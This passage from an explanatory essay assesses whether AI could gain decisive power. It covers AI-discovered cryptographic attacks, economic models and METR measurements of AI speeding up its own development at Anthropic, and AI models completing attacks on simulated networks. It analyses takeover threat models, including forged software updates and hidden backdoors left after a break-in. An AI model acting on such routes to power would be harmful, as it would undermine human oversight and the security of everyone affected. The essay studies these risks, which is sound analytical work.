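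That threshold could fall. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and a simpler method is sometimes faster. An algorithm that beat existing software on problems with a few thousand variables, particularly problems from real ciphers, would be evidence that the threshold had fallen.

### From mathematics to broken ciphers

The main way to turn mathematics into power is cryptanalysis, which means finding out how to read or forge encrypted messages without being given the key. Most secure connections on the internet begin with public-key cryptography, in which a website publishes one key and keeps a matching private key secret. In principle, anyone can compute the private key from the public one. No published method would do this within a human lifetime on ordinary computers, but there is no proof that such a method is impossible.

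Attackers have an advantage because they can test a new method quickly and realistically. They can take a public key, compute the private key and see at once whether it works. Because the test uses a real key, success carries over to other keys of the same kind.

The holder of such a method could read messages they had intercepted. They could also forge digital signatures, which prove who sent something, and so pass off a malicious update as coming from a software company. The holder would then control any computer that installs such updates automatically, without anyone guessing a password or clicking a link.

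Both uses require more than mathematics. To read a message, the attacker needs a copy of it, and tapping undersea cables or mobile networks takes equipment and staff. To use a forged signature, the attacker has to deliver it, for instance by taking over part of the network between the victim and the software company. An intelligence agency already has much of this capability. An AI company mostly does not, and neither would an AI system acting alone unless it was also a capable hacker, so the same discovery would be much more useful to an intelligence agency.

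### The lattice papers

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography that one of its internal models had produced. A lattice is a regular, grid-like pattern of points, which in cryptography has hundreds of dimensions. To break a lattice cipher, an attacker usually has to find a lattice point close to a given point, which is easy in two dimensions and seems to be very hard in hundreds. Lattices matter because ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, use them. Post-quantum ciphers run on ordinary computers but are meant to resist attack by quantum computers, which use quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster.

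Anthropic had shared the results on 16 November with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) highlights a quantum, quasi-polynomial-time attack on certain structured lattices. The extra algebraic regularity of these lattices makes the cipher more efficient but may also give an attacker more structure to exploit. Both standards use lattices of this kind.

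A quasi-polynomial running time is one like 2 to the power (log *n*)³. It grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. The formula here is an illustration and not the attack's real running time, but it shows why such an attack can look dramatic on paper and be useless in practice. Taking logarithms to base 2:

| Size *n* | Exhaustive search, 2ⁿ | Quasi-polynomial, 2 to the power (log *n*)³ |
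|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2 to the power 512 | 2 to the power 729 |
| 1,024 | 2 to the power 1,024 | 2 to the power 1,000 |
| 1,048,576 | 2 to the power 1,048,576 | 2 to the power 8,000 |

The new method does worse than the old one at the smallest size, about as well at the next, and far better at a size nobody uses. CIRG reached a similar conclusion about the real attack. If engineers scaled the standards up, security against quantum attack would grow much more slowly than people had believed. But at the sizes in the standards, the attack takes vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. CIRG called the attack's scale "galactic". An MIT cryptographer quoted in Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) thought it would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth".

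Finding the attack took only thought and ordinary computing, but running it would take a large quantum computer, and how fast one can be built depends on instruments. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main kinds of public-key cipher on the internet. Thirty-two years later, nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to break the keys that websites use. If physical science keeps its present pace, a quantum attack will give its discoverer very little advantage for years.

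NIST, the US standards agency, therefore left its post-quantum standards in place, announcing on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in the standards (NIST, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also told organisations to keep to their existing timelines for switching to post-quantum cryptography, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but cannot yet tell whether the improvements will make real keys easier to break.

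The papers also had good news for defenders. Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice cipher, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG regards this, together with other results in the papers, as meaningful evidence that mainstream unstructured-lattice systems are secure. An AI that is good at mathematics can therefore help people choose ciphers as well as break them, because each serious attack that fails makes a cipher a little more trustworthy.

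### The discoveries that nobody has published

More serious news came on 2 December, two days after the lattice papers. The National Security Agency (NSA), the main US eavesdropping and codebreaking agency, and two other US bodies revealed in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies judged that these discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

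The NSA also told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum ciphers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that its guidance listed several cryptographic methods to be removed, including some that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. The NSA did not describe these methods as broken. As a stopgap, it suggested older ciphers with longer keys, such as 3,072-bit RSA. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, told Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

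For a day it was unclear whether the warning was only about the lattice papers. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, then told journalists it was not. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes him as saying the discovery "is new, and that discovery is valid". Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

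On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

Outsiders have tried to guess which ciphers are affected, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the methods the NSA wanted removed that there may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers. The security writer Bruce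 Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve, P-256, was broken, but he noted that cryptographers use "broken" in their own way.

That last point makes a great deal of difference. Cryptographers may call a cipher broken as soon as somebody finds an attack faster than the best one they knew of. For a 256-bit elliptic curve, the best published attack on ordinary computers takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Suppose an attacker can carry out 10¹⁸ steps a second, which is a generous assumption:

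| Steps to find one private key | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | about 11 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | about 40,000 years |
| 2⁸⁰ | 14 days |
| 2⁶⁰ | about a second |

A cryptographer could call any attack in the last three rows a break. The first of those three would be useless. An attack taking 14 days would let a government target a few valuable keys, such as those that sign software, but not read everybody's messages. Only an attack taking about a second would make mass surveillance or mass forgery easy. The official assessment seems to rule out an attack that fast for now, but it is consistent with either of the slower ones.

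Two companies and two governments agree that the discoveries are real, which is good evidence, but the evidence of how serious they are is poor because the people who know are not free to say. If a practical attack on elliptic-curve cryptography does run on ordinary computers, it would be the clearest case yet of AI turning mathematics into power without a new instrument.

### How long would a secret last?

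A company that kept such an attack to itself could use it until someone noticed, as wartime codebreakers did. Anthropic and OpenAI instead told the US government, giving it a secret that its rivals might not have.

Two anonymous sources told Reuters that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and a "first look" at significant findings, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The sources added that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October. On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency was disputing such accounts.

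Secrecy would give the holder a long lead only if others could not find the same thing. The autumn's results suggest they often can. Two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days of each other, and two companies separately found weaknesses in ciphers now in use. These are only two cases, and Anthropic and OpenAI have not disclosed whether they found the same weaknesses. Both are also leading American companies with similar models, so their example is a poor guide to how quickly a less advanced rival would catch up. One Reuters source estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

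That may be too strong. A secret could last for years if finding it took an exceptional model or an enormous amount of computing. But the holder could never be sure it was still secret, because a rival who found the same attack would have good reason to keep quiet. A cautious holder would therefore want to replace its own vulnerable ciphers, which is hard to do across a whole country without anyone noticing. The NSA didn't name a broken cipher, but Valsorda found a plausible candidate within days by reading the agency's advice. Just knowing that an attack exists also helps rivals decide where to look.

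### How long does it take to replace a cipher?

Replacing a cipher usually takes longer than copying a discovery. The post-quantum standards already exist, but defenders still have to find every place where the old cipher is in use, change the software and test it. Some equipment cannot be updated at all, and the NSA warns that its owners may have to buy new hardware. They may have to do this even if the attacker needs no new apparatus.

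President Trump's June 2026 order gave US agencies until 2035 to finish. For the most important systems, Matishak and Martin report earlier deadlines of 2030 for the ciphers that protect keys and 2031 for digital signatures. NIST is preparing a faster timetable for retiring the old standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, though they had previously expected this to take several years. Even these rich software companies, which knew about the problem before almost anyone else, would finish up to eight months after Anthropic reportedly paused its research.

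Soghoian warns that a rushed changeover could take important systems down. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) recommends designing software so that engineers can swap one cipher for another without rebuilding everything around it, which can make the next changeover easier. CIRG also suggests combining two ciphers that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both.

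New ciphers don't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. The NSA believes that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. A state that had stored ten years of a rival's traffic could gain a great deal from breaking the encryption, even if the rival changed every cipher the next day. But the state would gain only information, some of it out of date, and would still have to find a way to use it.

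These times matter for the fourth premise, that rivals cannot catch up or retaliate. If a rival needs three months to find the same attack and the world needs several years to replace the cipher, the first discoverer has the attack to itself for only three months. After that, several governments can read and forge messages until the old cipher is replaced. This would badly damage everyone's security, but it would not put any one government in charge. The discoverer would gain more by using those first months to break into many important systems and leave hidden ways back in that would still work after the owners changed their ciphers.

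Some of the most important systems may still be out of an attacker's reach. According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA has not approved any of the methods on its removal list for use in US national security systems, though its order to find and remove them suggests that some operators use them anyway. Even so, an attacker who could forge the signature of any bank or software company might be unable to read American military orders, let alone prevent nuclear retaliation.

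## Software: growth models and measurements inside AI companies

A company that kept using its AI to build a better one could apply each new version to ciphers, hacking, persuasion and strategy. If the improvements came faster and faster, a lead of a few months might become too large for rivals to close. Economists have built growth models to work out when that would happen, and outside researchers have begun to measure progress inside one AI company.

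### Chips as scientific equipment

AI researchers need specialised chips, though not a collider. They use the chips to train the final models for customers, to run experiments that test which ideas work, and to run the AI systems that now do part of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

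Chips are more flexible than a collider, because an AI company already owns many of them and can move them between jobs overnight. The world's stock of AI computing power is more than tripling each year. But new chips must be manufactured, housed and powered, and local opposition helped to end at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. An AI that thought a hundred times faster than its predecessor would still have roughly the same number of chips next month, so the growth models mostly estimate how far AI research could speed up with the number of chips held fixed.

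### The feedback loop

A better algorithm lets a company train an equally good model with less computing. With the same chips as before, the company gets a more capable model instead, which helps its researchers find the next algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues measure algorithmic efficiency by how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level. By one such measure, training a model to the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, took about 700 times less computing in 2026.

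The strength of the loop matters more than its existence, because ideas usually get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, so the existence of a loop proves little. Economists measure the loop's strength with elasticities. The elasticity of one thing with respect to another is the percentage change in the first when the second rises by 1%.

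Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, *C* the capability of the models, and *D* the rate at which researchers add to *A*. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress accelerates by itself, with no extra people or chips, if

(elasticity of *D* to *A*) + (elasticity of *D* to *C*) × (elasticity of *C* to *A*) > 1.

The left-hand side is the total elasticity. It includes the direct effect of existing algorithms on finding new ones and the indirect effect through more capable models.

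As an invented example, suppose the direct effect is 0.4, 1% more efficiency makes models 0.8% more capable, and 1% more capability speeds up discovery by 0.5%. The total elasticity is then 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. When efficiency doubles, researchers add to it only 1.74 times as fast, so its percentage growth rate falls by 13%. The feedback loop speeds up research in this case, but not enough to keep growth from slowing. If 1% more capability sped up discovery by 1% instead of 0.5%, the total would be 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency would then make discovery 2.3 times as fast, and the growth rate would rise by 15%.

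In older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect has been well below 1, so companies have had to add more and more researchers just to keep growth steady. Even automating all AI research would not guarantee an acceleration, because progress would not speed up if each improvement made the next one hard enough to find. An "intelligence explosion" is therefore less certain than the mathematician I. J. Good claimed in 1965, when he argued that it would unquestionably follow once a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines.

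The strength of the loop can also change. If training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them, then even making that one free would only halve the total cost. Some improvements also have a ceiling. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can get at most twice as fast. An AI company's progress could therefore accelerate for a while, then stop accelerating without anyone intervening.

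### How far can thinking replace computing power?

The most disputed number in these models is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which describes how easily one input can replace another. The inputs here are thinking, by people or AI, and the compute used for experiments. Researchers can replace some experiments with thought, for instance by choosing better experiments, but perhaps not many.

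If the two inputs have equal weight, a standard formula for research output is

output = (½*K*^*r* + ½*L*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ.

*K* is research compute and *L* is thinking, each measured relative to its starting level. In this example, *K* stays at 1 while *L* rises to 100. If σ is 2, then *r* is ½, and output is (½ + ½ × 10)², or about 30. If σ is 0.5, then *r* is −1, and output is 1/(½ + ½ × 0.01), or 1.98. When σ is exactly 1, a separate version of the formula applies, and output is the square root of 100, or 10.

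| Increase in thinking, with fixed compute | Output if σ = 2 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 3.2 times | 1.82 times |
| 100 times | 30 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |
| 1,000 times | 266 times | 32 times | 1.998 times |

In the right-hand column, output always stays below 2, however much thinking the company adds. With σ at 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a project that is half thinking and half waiting. The ceiling depends on the weights as well as on σ, and would be 4 if compute had a weight of a quarter.

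Whitfill and Wu (2025) conclude in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that an explosion driven by software alone is possible if σ is above 1 and extra research effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling, and growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find as more are found. They consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

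### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from yearly figures on what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. Over that period computing became much cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily replace staff with computing will buy far more computing when its relative price falls, so the size of the companies' response indicates σ.

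The baseline model counts research compute. For every 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing, the companies used about 2.6% more computing per employee. That gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which would make thinking a good substitute for compute.

Their other model counts near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to a company's largest models. The largest models grew so fast that these experiments became more expensive even as computing got cheaper. If computing became ten times cheaper while models became a hundred times larger, for example, a full-size experiment would cost ten times more. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing and a shrinking share on wages, as they would if they could not do without the experiments. This model's estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically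 indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The data cannot show which model is right. There are fewer than thirty yearly observations, all from before AI was doing much research, and the staff figures do not separate researchers from other employees. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year, although the two sources may define research differently. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Assuming a constant ratio is especially awkward for the near-frontier model, because it implies that the number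 of near-frontier experiments a company had enough compute to run never changed.

The disagreement is about how small a useful experiment can be. If researchers can learn from a model a thousandth of the size of the largest ones, they can run a thousand times as many experiments with the same computing. Whitfill and Wu treat this advantage as fixed. But an AI that got steadily better at predicting large results from small ones would ease the bottleneck, because researchers could learn more from the same computing. AI companies could test this by randomly giving some research teams more AI labour and others more computing, then comparing their progress. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

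### Chips for running the researchers

An automated researcher also needs chips to run on. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models only this use of compute, leaving out experiments and training. Earlier models usually treat enough weak researchers as equal to one strong researcher. Tadepalli points out that this implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

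Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which still need people. Progress can increase what Tadepalli calls capability (the share of tasks that AI can do) or efficiency (the amount of work it does per chip). The loop needs both. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly and then waits for the humans. If only capability improves, the company has to spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more tasks.

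To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to humans, if research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do.

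An explosion requires each doubling of cumulative research to yield more than one doubling of both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli estimates that it yields 3.45 doublings of capability and 1.07 of efficiency, so efficiency only just meets the requirement. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are so poorly known. Two other results are more informative. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, and the speed of efficiency progress accounted for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs together.

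A company could meet both of Tadepalli's conditions and still run short of chips for experiments. A chip that is running AI for coding cannot run an experiment at the same time, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues don't need to know σ because they ask how much research productivity rises when models get slightly better. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. One unit of the index is a small improvement, such as the one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

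Under their condition, progress sustains itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first, the return to research, is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second, the response of capability to efficiency, is about 6.5 on this index. The third, the gain in research productivity from one more unit of capability, therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

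The evidence about that gain is thin. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 units more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers were estimating that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 units, a fourfold gain is about 9% per unit. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true gain per unit smaller. But they also think the gain per unit is rising, so it could be above this average for the latest models.

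The threshold is uncertain. One of the estimates they list puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and all else unchanged, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Tadepalli also found that estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. It does show which measurements would settle the question, and AI companies hold most of them.

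### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic gave outside researchers access to the company for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time researchers. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that METR depends on donations.

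METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

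When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop), notes that somebody looking only at public models could see one sudden jump and no lasting change of pace. That reading no longer fits once unreleased models are included.

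METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

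METR also looked for obstacles to further acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that it observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent progress from speeding up further. This finding bears most directly on σ, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind it from the public version, so readers cannot check it. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. METR was free to disclose that redactions had happened and to publish its highest-level conclusions.

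Two further details affect how much to trust the assessment. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between improving its models and making them safe. One member of METR's team had also been discussing a job at Anthropic, and received an offer but turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR disclosed both facts, and also that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

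The assessment also shows what the public misses when a company reports on itself. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

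### What a doubling implies

If AI doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to estimate by how much. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.)

Overall progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If each had contributed half of past progress and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress would have to be three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Because the split is uncertain, Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally and that σ is 1, so output rises with the square root of labour. Labour would then have to be four to nine times as fast. Because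 faster research uses up easy ideas sooner, Cotra suggests that the figure needed by now may be about ten. Anthropic's staff have informally put it at about twelve.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because the answer depends heavily on σ. Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling its progress would take a productivity gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times the fourfold gain its staff then reported. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research doubts both figures and guesses that people working 40 times as fast would much more than double progress. If algorithmic progress has to rise two and a half to three times, the equal-weights formula gives Anthropic's 40 times when σ is about 0.65, while Redwood's view fits a higher σ.

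METR's result counts against the most severe bottleneck. With equal weights and a σ of 0.5, no amount of extra thinking could double algorithmic progress, let alone triple it. If the acceleration is real and mostly due to AI, then either thinking replaces experiments better than a σ of 0.5 implies, or compute has less weight, or Anthropic was also expanding its experiments faster than before. But the formula cannot show how much further thinking could go, since a company at twice its old speed might already be halfway to a ceiling of four times that speed.

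A doubled pace of research also doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. Anthropic's staff and chips were growing throughout, whereas Cunningham and colleagues ask what would happen if that growth stopped. Below their threshold, AI can still speed up research for a while before ideas get harder to find and progress slows. Cotra's own extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. Evidence of compounding would be a pace that kept rising, from two to three and then four times the old rate, without faster growth in chips.

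A decisive advantage depends on the gap between the leader and its rivals, so it also matters whether the rivals speed up. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another and works at double speed for a year while the other does not. Its lead grows from three months to fifteen, measured at the old pace. If both double their speed, the gap is still three months of old-pace progress, but the follower now covers it in six weeks. A feedback loop operating at every leading company would therefore give the one in front less time to use its advantage.

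### From more code to better models

Anthropic's figures are much larger than METR's. Tom's Hardware reported that by mid-2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its programs, and Anthropic reported over 90% for September in its October securities filing. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that each engineer was contributing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter as in earlier years, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. According to the filing, code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

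Anthropic has also tried to measure research more directly. Its staff divided its model research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the time people spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. The company estimated, relying on ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of this work under human supervision in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

| Measure at Anthropic | Increase |
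|---|---|
| Code per engineer, third quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | over 45 times |
| Speed of work, by staff members' informal estimates | about 12 times |
| Rate of progress on well-specified tasks, estimated by METR | about 2 times |

The three rows use different starting points and methods, so the ratios between them mean little. But their order matches what the models predict if thinking and experiments are hard to substitute for each other. Writing code is only part of a researcher's work, which is itself only part of what improves a model. Engineers may also write more code simply because it has become easier.

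Estimates by staff are the weakest of the three. In 2025 Joel Becker and colleagues found that AI made the programmers they studied less productive, although tools have improved greatly since. Anthropic also had reasons to overstate or understate its progress. It was about to sell shares, and investors like fast progress, but a doubling caused by AI is the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold, while Anthropic's filing said only that it might do so imminently.

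### Do gains on checkable tasks spread?

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR calls the link to broader ability uncertain. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the capabilities index, found a recent acceleration on three measures, but these were also narrow, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Progress on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test, had not accelerated in the same way, though there was too little early data to be sure.

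The likely reason is how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This is easy when a computer can check the result, as it can with a program or a formal proof. It is much harder when the task is choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for a year whether the choice was good.

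METR's November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker on tasks that needed judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, was not surprised by the results.

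Designing useful tests is part of AI research, so this weakness might slow the feedback loop as well as limit its output. But models' judgement seems to be improving in some areas. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions by people and by Claude. Claude's decision was better 50% of the time with models released in 2025, and 64% of the time with one tested in April 2026.

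Narrow gains could keep the loop going even if broad ability lagged, because an AI needs only the skills that help it find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add a separate condition for broad ability to accelerate. It depends on how much of each algorithmic gain carries over to other work, and on whether that share is shrinking. In the earlier example with a total elasticity of 1.2, broad ability would stop accelerating if each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency reduced the carry-over by more than 0.2%. Progress in algorithms could then keep accelerating while the models' judgement improved at an ordinary rate.

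A narrow acceleration might soon become a broad one. An AI that was good only at optimising algorithms might find one that learns from very few examples, and that algorithm could learn skills for which companies have little training data. Nobody has shown that this will happen, and Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

A narrow acceleration would help mathematics and some parts of hacking much more than persuasion and strategy. The parts of hacking it would help are those where a computer can confirm success, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code that exploits it. Feedback on persuasion and strategy comes slowly, from people and events. Whoever had the acceleration might be able to break into a rival's networks long before their AI could give good advice about what to do once inside.

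## Hacking: results from practice networks and real programs

Hacking means getting information from a computer, or control over it, without the owner's permission. Of the five fields, it turns skill into power most directly. AI is getting better at it quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimates that the length of attack the best models can reliably carry out alone doubles about every five months, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats*. Most of the evidence comes from practice targets, so its relevance depends on how closely they resemble real ones.

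### Cheap attempts and costly ones

A hacker can test an attack on a downloaded copy of a web browser in seconds and see clearly whether it worked. An attack that works on the copy will usually work on other people's browsers too, because they run the same code.

Dave Chismon, a senior official at the British cyber agency NCSC, thinks that clear results of this kind let attackers make more use of AI than defenders can (his argument is summarised in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker's program can check whether a break-in worked, but a defender's program often has no clear sign that a defence worked, because a quiet week may mean only that nobody attacked. Defenders also have to act on the live systems they are protecting. A faulty security update can shut down the company that installs it, so a person has to weigh each change, whereas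 a failed attack usually does the attacker little harm.

Attackers lose much of this advantage when they have no good copy to practise on, as with a power station whose equipment and settings they do not know. Even a good copy does not include the people watching the real network, who may notice a failed attempt and respond. An attacker could fail 100,000 times on a private copy without anyone knowing, but if each attempt on a live network had a 1% chance of alerting somebody, the chance of being noticed within 100 attempts would be 63%.

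### AISI's practice networks

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a small, weakly defended company network of about 20 machines. An attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The later version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

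A small improvement on each step can sharply raise a model's chance of completing a long sequence. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to pass each one 96.3% of the time to finish in 3 attempts out of 10, and 98.4% of the time to finish in 6 out of 10. A model that gets stuck slightly less often can therefore be far more dangerous.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no weakness planted for models to find. Each model started with a connection to the network but no password, and its only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research systems. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results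 for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

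The two successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. Kelly is right that solving problems takes experiments as well as thought, but these experiments needed only a computer.

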